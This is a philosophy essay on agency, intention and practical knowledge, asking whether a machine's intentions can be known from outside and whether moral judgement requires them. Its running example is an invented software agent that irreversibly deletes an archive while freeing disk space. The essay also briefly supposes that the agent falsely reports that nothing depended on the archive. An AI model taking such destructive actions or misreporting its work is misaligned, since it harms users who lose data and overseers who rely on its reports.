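# Can a Machine's Intentions Be Known from Outside? Agency, the First Person and the Body

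## What separates an intentional action from mere behaviour?

The philosophy of action studies what it is to do something rather than have something happen to you. It contrasts intentional action, which someone does for a reason, with behaviour, which an observer can describe without settling whether anyone had a reason for it. Examples range from fire burning a log, through a cat stalking a bird, to a person knitting a sweater. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* uses cases like these to introduce a tradition, going back to Plato and Aristotle, that counts only things like the knitting as intentional action in the full sense. Software agents have no settled place in this range. People who work with them say that a program "tried" something or "meant to" do it. Whether an observer could ever justify such words depends first on what an intentional action is.

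### The deleted archive

In an invented case, the disk on a company's server is nearly full, and an administrator tells a software agent to free up some space. The agent lists the largest files, finds an archive that nobody has opened for two years, deletes it and reports that the disk now has 200 gigabytes free. The next morning someone needs last month's records. The backup system had stored those records only as a list of changes to the old archive, so nobody can restore them without it.

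What did the agent do? All of these answers are true:

- It sent a delete command to the operating system.
- It removed an old archive.
- It freed 200 gigabytes.
- It did what the administrator asked.
- It made last month's records unrecoverable.
- It made a light on the front of the server flicker.

If a human technician had done the job, most people would say she freed the space intentionally, and nobody would say she caused the flicker intentionally. It is less clear whether she lost the records intentionally. For the software agent, a sceptic could also say that it did none of these things intentionally, any more than the fire intentionally burns the log.

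The agent in the story runs on a language model, a neural network that developers train to predict how a text continues. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and a program picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Further training, on examples of good answers and on tasks that a grader scores, shifts the probabilities towards text that is useful to someone giving instructions. The model still only produces text, so to turn it into an agent, developers wrap it in a program that adds the task and a list of available tools to the text. When the model outputs a command in an agreed format, the program runs the command on a real machine and adds the result to the text for the model to continue from. This repeats until the model outputs a final report. Everything the disk-space agent did therefore began as text that the developers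 can keep, often including passages where the model works through the problem before it outputs a command.

### Subtracting the arm

Ludwig Wittgenstein posed the problem as a subtraction. Whenever someone raises an arm, the arm goes up, and he asked what remains of the raising once we take that movement away. An arm can go up without its owner raising it. Lynne Rudder Baker (2005), answering a reader on the website AskPhilosophers, imagined falling into water that pushes her arm up, or a strong person grabbing her arm and lifting it. In the second case, somebody other than the arm's owner intends it to rise. Baker concluded that raising one's arm requires a mental phenomenon of one's own, such as wanting, deciding or intending to raise it.

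The natural answer, versions of which go back to Descartes and Hobbes, treats an action as a movement plus a mental ingredient. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a number of philosophers think it is a mistake to analyse action as a sum at all. Baker was careful not to credit her answer to Wittgenstein, whose other remarks discourage the search for an ingredient. In *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein (1953) supposed that he did remember a single sensation from the moment of intending, and asked what right he would have to call it the intention. A particular tickle might accompany every one of his intentions without being the intention. His example of the natural expression of an intention was something observable, a cat stalking a bird. He also warned that a person can say "Now I'll deceive him" without meaning it seriously, so even the most explicit statement of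 an intention is insufficient evidence of one. This warning applies with some force to a system that outputs its plans as text.

### Anscombe's "Why?"

Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) begins with three ways people use the word. They express an intention for the future ("I'm going to clear some space tonight"). They say that someone acted intentionally (the technician deleted the archive on purpose, not by a slip of the finger). And they describe the intention with which someone acts (she deleted it to free space).

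Anscombe did not think the word "intention" has three meanings. She wrote that if we are tempted to say this of a word that is clearly not ambiguous, we are probably "pretty much in the dark" about the concept (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention*, 2009). In *Anscombe II*, a lecture handout, Holton picks out an example that shows well how she connected the uses. Someone going upstairs who is asked "Why?" can answer interchangeably "I am going to fetch my camera", "I am fetching my camera" or "in order to fetch my camera".

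Anscombe also used the question "Why?" to define intentional action. An action is intentional if "Why are you doing that?" applies to it in the sense that asks for a reason for acting. She saw that this definition threatens to be circular, since "the relevant sense of 'Why?'" and "reason for acting" need the same explanation, so she worked from cases. Someone who is asked "Why did you knock the cup off the table?" and replies "I thought I saw a face at the window and it made me jump" is giving a cause. Someone who is asked "Why did you kill him?" and replies "He killed my father" is giving a reason. Both replies mention something that happened earlier, so timing cannot be what separates reasons from causes. Part of her answer was that ideas of good and harm are involved in the revenge but not in the jump.

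The question "Why?" most clearly fails to apply when the person replies "I was not aware I was doing that". If the reply is "For no particular reason", the question still applies and the action is still intentional. Anscombe compared this to answering "None" when someone asks how much money is in your pocket, since that question also makes sense even though the answer is "None".

Her best-known example applies this to a man pumping water into the tank that supplies a house. Someone has poisoned the source, and the people in the house are party chiefs who control a great state and are exterminating the Jews. The poisoner has told the man all this, and that better rulers may follow if the chiefs die. The University of Notre Dame's *Anscombe's Intention* reprints the passage, which also describes the man's arm going up and down, muscles with Latin names contracting, the pump clicking out a rhythm,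 and the arm throwing a shadow on a rockery that looks from one spot like a face. She asks what the man is doing.

When asked why he is moving his arm, the man in Anscombe's example says he is pumping. Asked why he is pumping, he says he wants to poison the household, and he wants to poison them to get good men into power. Each answer gives a further description under which his one movement is intentional. In *Intention*, an encyclopedia entry on Anscombe's book, Michael Thompson (1998) points out that this order is the reverse of the man's own reasoning, which runs from the end he wants to the means within his reach. If asked why he is making a face on the rockery, the man says he had no idea that he was, so he is making the face but not intentionally.

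So behaviour is intentional only *under a description*, and the same movement can be intentional under one description and not under another. In the disk-space case, the useful questions are whether the agent intentionally freed space and whether it intentionally destroyed the records.

Anscombe added a complication to the second of those. Suppose the man knows about the poison but says "I didn't care about that, I was only doing my job". She held that this reply is not among the answers that mark an action as intentional, so he does not intentionally poison anyone. She then asked whether a person can determine what his intentions are just by saying so. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on intention, however, the paid pumper poisons the household intentionally, although he neither intended nor wanted the harm. If the disk-space agent had read in a note that last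 month's records depended on the archive, the loss of the records would be a disputed case of this kind. If nothing it had read mentioned the link, the loss would look more like the face on the rockery.

Anscombe's question "Why?" applies only where a person already knows what he is doing without having to observe himself, which she called practical knowledge. If we ask the agent why it deleted the archive, it will almost certainly output "to free disk space", because that is how such a text continues. This reply does not prove that the agent had practical knowledge when it ran the command.

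### Caused in the right way

Anscombe denied that we describe any extra feature an action had at the time when we call it intentional. Donald Davidson thought this left out the force of "because" in "she did it because she wanted to free up space". In a 1963 paper, reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001), he proposed that the "because" is causal.

On Davidson's account, every action done for a reason has a *primary reason*, which has two parts. One is a "pro attitude", such as a desire, towards actions that have some property. The other is a belief that this action, under a given description, has that property. The technician wants to do something that will free space, and she believes that deleting the archive will. Davidson's second thesis was that the primary reason causes the action. He kept Anscombe's point about descriptions. In his example, a man flips a switch, turns on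 the light, illuminates the room and, without knowing it, alerts a prowler. These are four descriptions of one action. The man's wanting the light on explains why he flipped the switch but not why he alerted the prowler.

Causes come into the account of intentional action because people often have reasons that they do not act on. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Larry goes to the barber. He wants a haircut, and he would also like a bottle of cream soda, which the barber sells. Either desire would make sense of the trip. If he went for the haircut, something has to make that true, and Davidson proposes that his desire for a haircut caused the trip.

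The philosopher A. I. Melden objected to the view that intentions cause actions. He argued that causes and effects must be logically independent, but nobody counts as intentionally signalling a turn unless he intends to signal. Davidson replied that the logical connection is between our descriptions of events, while causation is between the events themselves. For example, the sun causes sunburn, even though a burn only counts as sunburn if the sun caused it.

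Other philosophers accept the challenge and answer it without appealing to causes. They say Mary ate asparagus because it is healthy, rather than for its taste, if she would not have eaten it had it been unhealthy and would have eaten it even if it tasted bad. Nobody can rerun Mary's dinner to check this, but an engineer can rerun a program with one fact changed, and formal tests of machine intention rely on such reruns.

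Davidson himself raised the serious problem for the causal theory, with the example of a climber holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he believes that loosening his grip would do it. The thought so unnerves him that his hands loosen and the man falls. His desire and belief fit the movement exactly and caused it, yet he did not let go intentionally, and he may not have done anything at all. Philosophers call this *deviant causation*. It shows that the belief and the desire must cause the movement "in the right way" for the movement to be intentional. When he wrote the 1963 paper, Davidson believed that someone could say what the right way is without circularity, but ten years later he wrote that he despaired of spelling it out.

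The most promising repair appeals to guidance: in real action, the desire keeps guiding the movement after starting it. Had the rope been sticky, a climber who meant to let go would have pulled his fingers free, while the nervous climber's hands would not have adjusted. Cases where the deviance comes after the movement need a different repair. Suppose a man shoots at his enemy and misses, but the noise stampedes wild pigs that trample the enemy to death. The usual suggestion here is that events must roughly follow the agent's plan. Neither repair is generally accepted.

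Deviant causation is easy to build in software. Suppose the disk-space agent, before deleting anything, starts a disk scan so large that the server runs out of memory and restarts, and the restart frees space by emptying a temporary folder. The instruction to free space led to this result, and disk readings from before and after show the change the administrator asked for. But nothing in the process was guiding it towards that result, and if the folder had been empty, the restart would have freed no space. In the original story, if deleting one file had freed no space, the agent would presumably have moved on to another large file. An engineer can look for that kind of adjustment, though whether it is enough for intention is a further question.

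Davidson also changed his mind about which of Anscombe's three uses of "intention" is basic. He had started with the intention with which someone acts and expected to explain the other two in terms of it. Then he considered a person who intends to build a squirrel house but never starts. There is no action to redescribe, so the intention seems to be a state in its own right, and he came to treat intending as basic. Most philosophers since have agreed. The most developed account is Michael Bratman's, on which an intention is a commitment that closes deliberation, resists reconsideration and lets a person fit other plans around it.

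### Intention is not intentionality

In philosophy, *intentionality* means the property of being about something. A belief that the archive is old is about the archive, and so are a fear of losing it and the sentence "the archive is old". An intention to delete the archive also has intentionality, since it is about deleting the archive, but most things with intentionality, including the three above, are not intentions. A researcher who found a pattern inside a language model that stood for the archive might therefore have evidence of intentionality without yet having found that the system intended to do anything with the archive.

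### Two kinds of outside

The contrast between "outside" and "inside" hides a similar trap, because it covers three viewpoints.

A *behavioural description* uses inputs, outputs and circumstances. For the disk-space agent, it would cover the instruction, the commands, the text the model produced and the state of the disk before and after. A *mechanistic description* adds the internal workings, such as the numbers in the network, how they change as the model processes the instruction, and perhaps the training that set them. The observer can now see inside the machine but still describes it in the third person. *The agent's own perspective* is the standpoint of someone who is deciding what to do, or who can say "I am freeing up space" without first checking the log. Part of the dispute is whether a language-model agent has such a standpoint.

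Davidson's theory gives a reason to look for the mechanism behind a movement. An observer cannot tell by looking at the climber's hands whether he let go from nerves or on purpose, because the difference lies in how the movement came about. Philosophers who draw on Kant object that any search for causes is misguided, because agency has to be understood from the agent's standpoint. Anscombe fits neither camp neatly. She made the agent's grasp of what he is doing part of the action itself, but she also insisted, in a passage Holton quotes, that the study of intention should first consider what a man physically does, which others had considered last.

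The most permissive position is that behaviour is enough for a machine to count as having intentions. Someone who takes Daniel Dennett's intentional stance predicts what a system will do by assuming that it acts rationally on beliefs and desires, without examining its mechanism. Some critics object only that different mechanisms could produce the same behaviour, in which case examining the network's internals might help. Others hold that even a complete third-person description of the mechanism would leave out something that intention requires. They disagree about whether this is the agent's knowledge of its own action, its capacity to think of itself as itself, a stake in its own survival, or felt experience.

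## Does conduct need an intention behind it to be judged morally?

Whether the disk-space agent has intentions matters beyond the philosophy of mind if moral judgements depend on the answer. Two technicians might send the same command and delete the same archive, one to free space and the other to ruin a colleague who needs last month's records. Most people would judge the two very differently, but it is less obvious whether they would be judging the loss, the deletion or the technician.

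### An outcome, an act and an agent

The loss of the records is an outcome, and it is equally bad for whoever needs them whether the technician deleted them or lightning struck the server. The deletion is an act, which can be right or wrong. The technician is an agent, who can deserve blame or credit.

In *On Artificial Moral Agency*, a doctoral thesis in philosophy, Semler (2025) uses examples to distinguish bad outcomes, wrong acts and responsibility. If a pedestrian slips on an icy pavement and hurts their back, the outcome is bad, but the ice has done nothing wrong. A man who is coerced into stealing his coworker's dog acts wrongly, though it would be reasonable not to hold him responsible. A giraffe that makes off with a bank's money has not stolen it, since stealing is a moral concept and giraffes have no moral concepts, but the manager who put the giraffe in charge of security did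 act wrongly.

An outcome can be bad without an intention behind it. Moral judgment of acts and agents does seem to require one, though carelessness looks like a counterexample. A technician who deletes an archive without checking what depends on it intends no harm but is still at fault. Davidson's view of agency can accommodate this case, since he held that a person is the agent of an event only if what he did was intentional under some description. If someone deliberately empties a cup of coffee, thinking it is tea, then spilling the coffee is something he did, because he meant to empty the cup. It would not be something he did if another person had jogged his arm. Likewise, the technician meant to delete the archive, so losing the records is something she did, though she did not intend it. A system that did nothing intentionally under any description could not be careless in this way,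 and any harm it caused would be more like harm caused by ice.

### Judging the heart

In his *Ethics*, the twelfth-century philosopher Peter Abelard argued that a person sins by consenting to what he believes he should not do, and that carrying out the deed adds nothing to his guilt. He gave the example of two men who hang the same criminal, one out of zeal for justice and the other out of an old hatred. Abelard concluded that one man acts well and the other badly, though they do the same thing, because their intentions differ.

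Abelard saw that human judges have to punish deeds, because deeds are what they can see and only God can weigh the consent behind them. In his example, a poor mother takes her baby under her own clothes to keep it warm, falls asleep and smothers it. He thought her free of fault, but he explained that a bishop would still give her a heavy penance to make other mothers more careful.

Immanuel Kant's *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) opens with the claim that only a good will is good without qualification. A good will that achieved nothing, through bad luck or lack of means, would keep its full worth. Kant's shopkeeper charges every customer the same fair price because it is good for business. His conduct accords with duty but has no moral worth, because he does not act *from* duty. Kant added that even the strictest self-examination cannot rule out a hidden motive of self-interest.

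In an early Buddhist discourse, the Buddha tells his monks that by karma he means intention (*cetanā*), because a person first intends and then acts in body, speech or thought. A commentary illustrates this with the story of a blind elder who crushes insects as he walks up and down at night. Other monks report him, and the Buddha replies that the elder did no wrong, because he did not see the insects and had no intention of killing. According to early Buddhist accounts, Jain teachers of the time ranked bodily deeds as the most serious kind.

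These three traditions make different claims. The Buddhist doctrine is about what a deed brings upon the person who does it. Kant's is about whether conduct earns moral credit, and he allows that the self-interested shopkeeper does what duty requires. Only Abelard makes the goodness of the deed itself depend on the intention, and his own example raises doubt about this, because if the court sentenced the criminal justly, the hangman who hates him was presumably still permitted to hang him.

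### Two bombers

The best-known attempt to make permissibility depend on intention is the *doctrine of double effect*, which Catholic theologians developed from a passage of Thomas Aquinas on killing in self-defence. It permits an act with a good and a bad effect on four conditions:

- The act is not wrong in itself.
- The agent aims only at the good effect.
- The bad effect is not the means to the good one.
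- The good is important enough to justify the bad.

The standard illustration of the doctrine of double effect has two pilots on the just side of a war. The factory bomber destroys a munitions plant, foreseeing that the blast will kill the civilians who live beside it. The terror bomber kills the same number of civilians to frighten the enemy into surrender. Both raids shorten the war by the same amount. The doctrine permits the factory raid but not the terror raid, because only the terror bomber needs the civilians to die.

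Judith Jarvis Thomson objected in *Self-Defense* (1991) to making an act's permissibility depend on the agent's intention, because nobody could use such a principle as advice. If a pilot asks whether he may bomb a town that contains both a munitions factory and a children's hospital, it would be absurd to answer that it depends on what he would intend as he released the bombs. He needs to consider the facts about the town rather than his own intentions. Thomson later made the same point about a dying patient whose pain only a lethal dose of a drug will relieve. If the only available doctor would give it wanting the patient dead, it hardly follows that the patient must go without. On her view, a bad intention shows something bad about the person but doesn't change whether the act is permissible.

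T. M. Scanlon's *Moral Dimensions* (2008) explains why the doctrine of double effect could seem right to so many people even if it is mistaken. We use the same moral principle to decide what to do and to criticise how someone else decided. For bombing, the principle is roughly that destroying munitions can justify civilian deaths but spreading terror cannot. A terror bomber usually acts wrongly because there is no munitions factory below him, so nothing justifies the deaths. If he bombs a factory because he wants the civilians nearby dead, he does something permissible for an appalling reason. Scanlon allows that intentions sometimes do affect whether an act is permissible, because they help to predict what a person will do next and because some acts, such as a show of friendship, count as something different when the person is faking.

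Defenders of the doctrine reply that it tells pilots which plan they may adopt, not to examine their own thoughts, and that the two plans differ in more than the thoughts that go with them. Thomas Nagel wrote in *The View from Nowhere* (1986) that someone who aims at a harm is guided by it, so if the victims move, he has to follow. In Bratman's example, the terror bomber must also decide on a troop movement that would bring some military advantage but alarm the enemy into evacuating the civilians. He has to reject the movement because it would spoil his plan, while the factory bomber has no such reason. This reply works well for conduct that goes on long enough to need adjusting, but less well for a single bomb, which leaves nothing to adjust once it has been dropped.

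Jonathan Bennett also objected that the terror bomber strictly needs the civilians only to *seem* dead until the enemy surrenders. His plan would work just as well if they all came back to life afterwards, so even he may not intend their deaths. Warren Quinn's 1989 revision of the doctrine avoids this problem by condemning the terror bomber for deliberately involving the civilians in something that serves his purpose precisely because it involves them, knowing that it will kill them. This still distinguishes him from the factory bomber, who has no use for them.

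Consequentialists judge acts by their results, so they consider two bombing raids with the same results equally right or wrong. John Stuart Mill wrote that whoever saves a person from drowning does right, whether from duty or in the hope of payment. But Mill distinguished intention from motive and thought intention mattered. On his view, a tyrant who pulls his enemy out of the sea in order to torture him is doing something different from a rescuer, because the torture is part of what he intends to do. Henry Sidgwick proposed counting every foreseen consequence as intended, which means that both bombers intend the deaths. Consequentialists treat an intention mainly as evidence of what will happen next, and blame as a practice to keep where it does good.

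### Morality without a mind

If conduct is judged by its results, a machine might be a moral agent without having a mind. Floridi and Sanders (2004) defend such a view, which they call "mind-less morality", in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*. They first fix a *level of abstraction*, a list of the features an observer takes into account. At that level, a system is an agent if it is interactive (it and its surroundings act on each other), autonomous (it can change its state without an outside stimulus) and adaptable (it can change the rules by which its state changes). If it can also cause good or harm, it is a moral agent.

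Floridi and Sanders imagine watching two entities in a hospital, both of which meet the conditions. One kills a patient and the other cures her. One is human and the other is software, but the observer can't tell which is which from anything on the observer's list. They conclude that anyone who counts the human as a moral agent at this level should count the software too. They judge the software's goodness by a measurable threshold, such as the share of email that a spam filter may misfile. For the disk-space agent, the threshold could be zero unrecoverable records, and deleting the archive would breach it.

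They do not blame the software. They call a system *accountable* for a harm if it is the source of the harm, and *responsible* only if it also had the right intentional states. Oedipus was the source of his father's death but did not mean to kill his father. A search-and-rescue dog saves lives, although to the dog the search is a game. For a bad program, they suggest modifying it, disconnecting it or deleting it without a backup. Like the penance in Abelard's story, these measures aim to prevent harm and do not presuppose guilt.

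One problem with the account is that whether something is an agent depends on which features the observer lists. Floridi and Sanders give the example of Menace, a set of about 300 matchboxes filled with coloured beads, which learns to play noughts and crosses. Each bead stands for a move, and the operator removes beads after a loss and adds them after a win. Someone who watches a long series of games sees Menace's choice of moves change with experience, so for them it is adaptable and an agent. Someone who can also see the beads and the operator's instructions sees it follow one fixed procedure, so for them it is not an agent. Floridi and Sanders accept this, and they think the view without the code is the right one for most software, because users cannot read the code. But then the disk-space agent could be a moral agent for the administrator and not for the developers, who can inspect the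 whole network. This notion of moral agency would not help the two sides settle a dispute about who should answer for the lost records.

Another problem is that the account starts from a broad idea of action. Wong (2025) objects that much of the literature, including later work by Floridi, assumes that artificial systems can act and does not address how that is possible. Floridi has since made this assumption an explicit thesis. The notice for his lecture, Moritz College of Law's *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent*, describes AI as a new kind of agency that works without understanding or intention. This use of "agency" is coherent, but it leaves open whether anything such a system does can be morally wrong, as opposed to harmful.

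### The missing intending

Johnson (2006), in *Computer systems*, keeps the traditional theory of action and checks computers against it. She lists five conditions:

1. The agent has mental states, one of which is an "intending to act".
2. The agent's body does something.
3. The mental states cause that bodily event.
4. The event has an effect on the world.
5. The effect falls on someone whom it can help or harm.

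She thinks a computer can easily meet the last four conditions if "internal states" replaces "mental states" in the third. For example, states inside the machine can cause it to send a signal that turns off a patient's life support. She argues that computers fail the first condition because they have no mental states, and that they would still lack an intending to act even if we agreed to call some of their states mental.

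To show what an intending adds to beliefs and desires, Johnson describes two men, John and Jack. Both believe Mary is about to do something terrible, want to stop her, and see a gun at hand. John shoots and Jack does not. Since their beliefs and desires are identical, the difference must be that John formed an intending to act. Johnson traces this to his freedom, which she admits is somewhat mysterious. She also considers computers whose behaviour is not fully determined, and replies that we cannot know whether their indeterminacy resembles ours in the way that matters.

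That reply supports a weaker conclusion than the one she draws. If nobody can know whether a computer has the relevant kind of freedom, nobody knows that it lacks it, yet she concludes that computers can never be moral agents on their own. The case of John and Jack does not establish the link to freedom either. On Bratman's account of intention, John might differ from Jack only in having settled on a plan, and whether a machine can settle on a plan depends on how it works.

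*Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) challenges Johnson's denial that computers have mental states. It defines beliefs as representations of how things are, and desires as representations of a state to bring about or as rankings of such states. It argues that, on these definitions, there are good reasons to see many AI systems as agents with beliefs and desires, and that whether a given system has stable states of this kind is largely an empirical matter. Semler uses similar theories of mind but concludes that existing language models do not have such states. Both accounts therefore reject Johnson's view that machines cannot have such states in principle, though they disagree about current machines.

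Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, sides with Johnson in an argument about language models. He grants that we can assess their outputs against moral norms, but argues that the models do not own those outputs as commitments and that reasons do not guide them. He also denies that randomness gives a model choices. This counts against Floridi and Sanders, who held that a system has all the freedom moral agency needs if it is not deterministic. If the disk-space agent ran again from the same starting text, a different random draw of tokens might leave the archive intact, but nobody would say that the agent had reconsidered. Keshet is right that a random draw is not a choice. He further claims that a model's workings are only a probabilistic mapping from inputs to outputs, but this does not by itself show that the model never acts for reasons. A complete description of a human brain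 might mention only cells and chemicals, and we could not conclude from that alone that the person never acts for reasons.

Johnson calls computers moral *entities* because people design them to respond in particular ways. She compares them to a landmine that kills a child years after a war. Neither the designer nor the soldiers who buried it intended to kill that child, but their intentions explain why the mine was there and why it exploded, so it is not morally neutral in the way a rock is. She then describes a program that searches the internet for vulnerable computers, plants a worm in each one and gets better at it with practice. Its designer and its user may no longer know exactly how it works. In her view, this means only that they took a risk when they released it.

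### Moral zombies

Philosophers of mind use the word "zombie" for an imaginary creature that behaves exactly like a human being but feels nothing. In *Moral zombies*, Véliz (2021) argues that a zombie that gave to charity and broke promises would not be a moral agent, and that algorithms are not moral agents either. Moral agents have to respond to reasons, and on her view a reason is something that matters to the agent. A robot that offers to carry a stranger's heavy shopping is following an instruction. The strain in the stranger's arms is no reason for the robot to help, because it has never felt strain and has no desire to relieve it. An algorithm that finds customers for worthless college degrees by searching the poorest postcodes cannot wonder whether it is preying on people, or quit for more ethical work.

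Véliz's claim that nobody can persuade an algorithm by giving it good reasons is now out of date, because present language models refuse many requests on moral grounds and often change their answers when a user offers an argument. This does not refute her deeper claim, since she would say that a system that feels nothing cannot care about the reasons it recites. Semler's *Moral Agency without Consciousness* (2025) replies that intending to raise an arm need not feel like anything, and that a philosophical zombie could recognise its wrongdoing, explain it and offer compensation.

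Véliz also worries that people who treat algorithms as moral agents will excuse their makers. Floridi and Sanders separate accountability from responsibility, and she objects that identifying someone as a moral agent already means treating them as open to praise and blame. Floridi and Sanders argue that moral assessment is wider than praise and blame, since parents correct small children long before the children are responsible for what they do. Véliz's worry is a good reason to be careful with the phrase "moral agent" in a courtroom or a press release, but it is not evidence about whether a machine has intentions. Nor would a machine's having intentions excuse the company that made it.

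### The judgements that go missing

Suppose the sceptics are right and the disk-space agent intends nothing. It is still bad that the records are gone. The agent is still unsafe, and its owner has reason to repair it or switch it off. The administrator may have been careless to let it delete files with no separate copy, and the vendor may have been careless to sell it without testing for this. Courts can make either of them pay. The judgements that go are these:

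- **That it acted wrongly.** It did "the wrong thing" only as a malfunctioning printer does. Semler distinguishes this sense, failing to perform a function, from committing a moral wrong.
- **That it lied, stole or betrayed anyone.** These words have an intention built into them. If the agent reported that nothing depended on the archive, the report would be false and harmful, but it would not be a lie.
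- **That it attempted something.** A person who tries to destroy the records and lacks the password has done wrong although nothing was lost. If the agent's command failed in the same way, there would be only a warning about what it may do next time.
- **That the loss was its aim, or only a side effect.** The doctrine of double effect would have nothing to apply to, though an engineer would still want to know whether the system steers towards such losses.
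- **That it deserves blame, credit or forgiveness.**

*Computing and Moral Responsibility*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reports Andreas Matthias's argument that a *responsibility gap* grows as computers become more complex and people less able to control them directly. Semler argues that a machine without intentions commits no wrong, so no culprit is missing, though careless people may have contributed to the bad outcome. A responsibility gap requires an agent that can act wrongly but cannot be held responsible for it. Semler's example is a child put in charge of distributing welfare benefits, who shares them out unfairly. A machine with intentions and some moral concepts, but too little moral understanding to be responsible, would be in the same position. Attributing intentions to machines could therefore create a responsibility gap, even though people hope it would close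 one.

If everyone involved took reasonable care, a person who lost their records has nobody to blame. They can still ask who should bear the loss, as they could if lightning had struck the server.

Semler holds that handing a moral decision to a system without intentions turns what should have been an action into mere behaviour, and that this is wrong even if the system decides accurately. On this view, a claimant whose benefits a program calculates correctly has still lost something, because nobody decided the case for a reason. A consequentialist would ask what harm that does if the payment is right and arrives on time.

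## Do agents know their own actions in a way no observer can?

A clerk who decides a benefits claim for a reason can normally tell you what she is doing, and why, without checking, while a colleague has to look at the form on the clerk's desk or ask her. Anscombe held that everyone who acts intentionally has this practical knowledge, which does not rest on observation.

Li (2026) explains in *The Role of Observation in Practical Knowledge* that Anscombe used "observation" for cases where a person has sensations that they could describe separately and that serve as their criterion for what they say. Anscombe used our knowledge of where our limbs are as an example of knowledge without observation, since you do not usually work out that your legs are crossed from separate sensations of pressure and warmth.

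The thesis is harder to believe about things that happen beyond the body. If a man is painting a wall yellow, how can he know without observation that the wall is turning yellow? Anscombe rejected the answer that he knows without observation only what he intends and how he is moving his arm, and that he learns what happens to the wall by looking. That answer would turn the action into something inside him, and it would be "just a grace of fate" if the wall changed colour as he meant it to. Her own formula was "I do what happens". *Practical Knowledge of What Happens* (Özaltun, 2016) argues that she meant it without qualification. Opening a window just is making certain movements with a certain result, so someone who knows that they are opening the window knows that this is happening.

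It follows that actions are not private on Anscombe's view. A neighbour can know that the man is painting the wall, which is the same fact the man knows. The neighbour lacks only the man's *way* of knowing it.

### The shopper and the detective

Anscombe explained the difference with a man who goes round town with a shopping list while a detective follows him, writing down everything he buys. If all goes well, the two lists match. Suppose both lists include "butter", but the man has put margarine in his basket. The detective's record is wrong and he should correct it, whereas the shopper's mistake is in what he did, not in his list. It would be absurd for the shopper to fix his mistake by changing "butter" to "margarine" on his list. This is true whether he wrote the list himself or his wife gave it to him, because in both cases he is supposed to buy what is on it.

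Campbell gives a similar example in *An Epistemology for Practical Knowledge*. She thinks she is drinking her own coffee, and you tell her that the cup is yours. She will usually put the cup down and pick up her own, rather than just change her mind about whose coffee it is and carry on drinking.

Anscombe took from Theophrastus the remark that in such cases the mistake is in the performance and not in the judgement. The remark is about whether the words or the deed has to change. In *Understanding “Practical Knowledge”* (2015), Schwenkler argues that Anscombe did not mean that the shopper still *knows* he is buying butter while he buys margarine. That would be impossible, because nobody can know something false. Anscombe discussed a man who says "Now I press Button A" as he presses Button B. What he says is untrue, so it does not express knowledge.

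### "The cause of what it understands"

Most knowledge depends on its object. In Campbell's example, she knows that the pangolin is endangered because it is endangered. Anscombe called this kind of knowledge *speculative* and contrasted it with practical knowledge, which she described, in a phrase borrowed from Thomas Aquinas, as "the cause of what it understands". Aquinas was mainly concerned with God, who does not learn about the world by inspecting it, since the world exists because of what he knows. But he also compared God to an architect, who knows the house before it is built, while other people learn about it from the house itself.

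Schwenkler and several other interpreters think that by "cause" here Anscombe meant a *formal* cause, Aristotle's term for what makes something the kind of thing it is. A more natural reading would be that a thought occurs first and then sets the body moving, much as Thomas Hobbes held that voluntary movements begin as tiny motions inside the body. In Schwenkler's example, Vashti moves her hand down, cracks an egg, makes a soufflé and so prepares her daughter's breakfast. Someone could make the same movements while making an omelette, or lunch. Vashti is cracking the egg *in order to* make a soufflé because that is how she understands what she is doing. Without that understanding, the egg might still break, but she would not be breaking it as a means to anything.

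If Anscombe is right, even a complete detective's record, with the path of every molecule in Vashti's kitchen, would leave out something that makes these events the making of a soufflé. The missing item is not a feeling that accompanies the cooking, since a practised cook may feel nothing in particular. Anscombe wrote that the agent's knowledge is not a "mere extra feature" of events that we could otherwise describe in the same way. She compared actions to writing on a blackboard. A chemist could list every grain of chalk without mentioning that the chalk forms a sentence.

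The comparison with writing also limits what the argument can prove. Anyone who knows the language can read the sentence on the board, even though it is not on the chemist's list. Similarly, someone who watches Vashti long enough can usually tell that she is making a soufflé. So Anscombe's argument counts against defining intentional action in terms of movements and molecules. It does not show that an observer cannot find out what someone is intentionally doing, or that two people could be physically identical while only one of them acted intentionally.

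### Leaves in the wind

The account so far has a gap. Wittgenstein imagined leaves that say "Now I'll go this way, now I'll go that way" as the wind blows them about. Even if the leaves thought of their flight as a journey with a purpose, they would not be agents, because their thoughts would make no difference to where they go.

Schwenkler fills the gap with an idea from Aquinas, for whom practical knowledge must concern something within the knower's power and aim at bringing it about. Builders who work out how a house could be built merely out of interest do not have knowledge with this aim, but the shopper does. If he comes to believe that the packet in his hand is margarine, he will put it back and look for butter, unless he changes his mind about what to buy. If he had picked up the packet only to see what it was, he would only have revised his opinion. For Schwenkler, an agent's knowledge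 of what she is doing is practical because she uses it to keep the action on course.

An observer can look for this kind of guidance. If the man at the pump denies that he means to poison anyone, Anscombe suggested, we can test him by telling him that the poison is old and won't work. If he is frustrated, or goes to find fresh poison, he was lying. She admitted the method is imperfect, because he might hide his reaction or give up the plan.

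### Ten carbon copies

Davidson gave the best-known counterexample to Anscombe's thesis. A man writes on a stack of paper, with carbon sheets in between to copy his writing onto the pages below. He presses hard because he intends to make ten legible copies, but he neither knows nor is confident that the pen is marking the bottom page. If he is in fact making ten copies, Davidson wrote, he is certainly doing it intentionally. So a person can do something intentionally without knowing they are doing it.

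Some philosophers reply that the man does know what he is *trying* to do, or what he intends. This is true, but it gives up the claim Anscombe cared about most. As Özaltun points out, knowing what you are trying or intending to do falls short of knowing what happens, so the painter would know his own mind but would learn what is happening on the wall only by watching it.

Another reply is that the man knows what he is doing under other descriptions, such as "writing" and "pressing hard". This fits Anscombe's view that actions are intentional only under descriptions, and it preserves a weaker thesis, that anyone who acts intentionally knows *something* they are doing. But if Davidson is right, the man also acts intentionally under the description "making ten copies", and Anscombe held that such descriptions come from the agent's knowledge.

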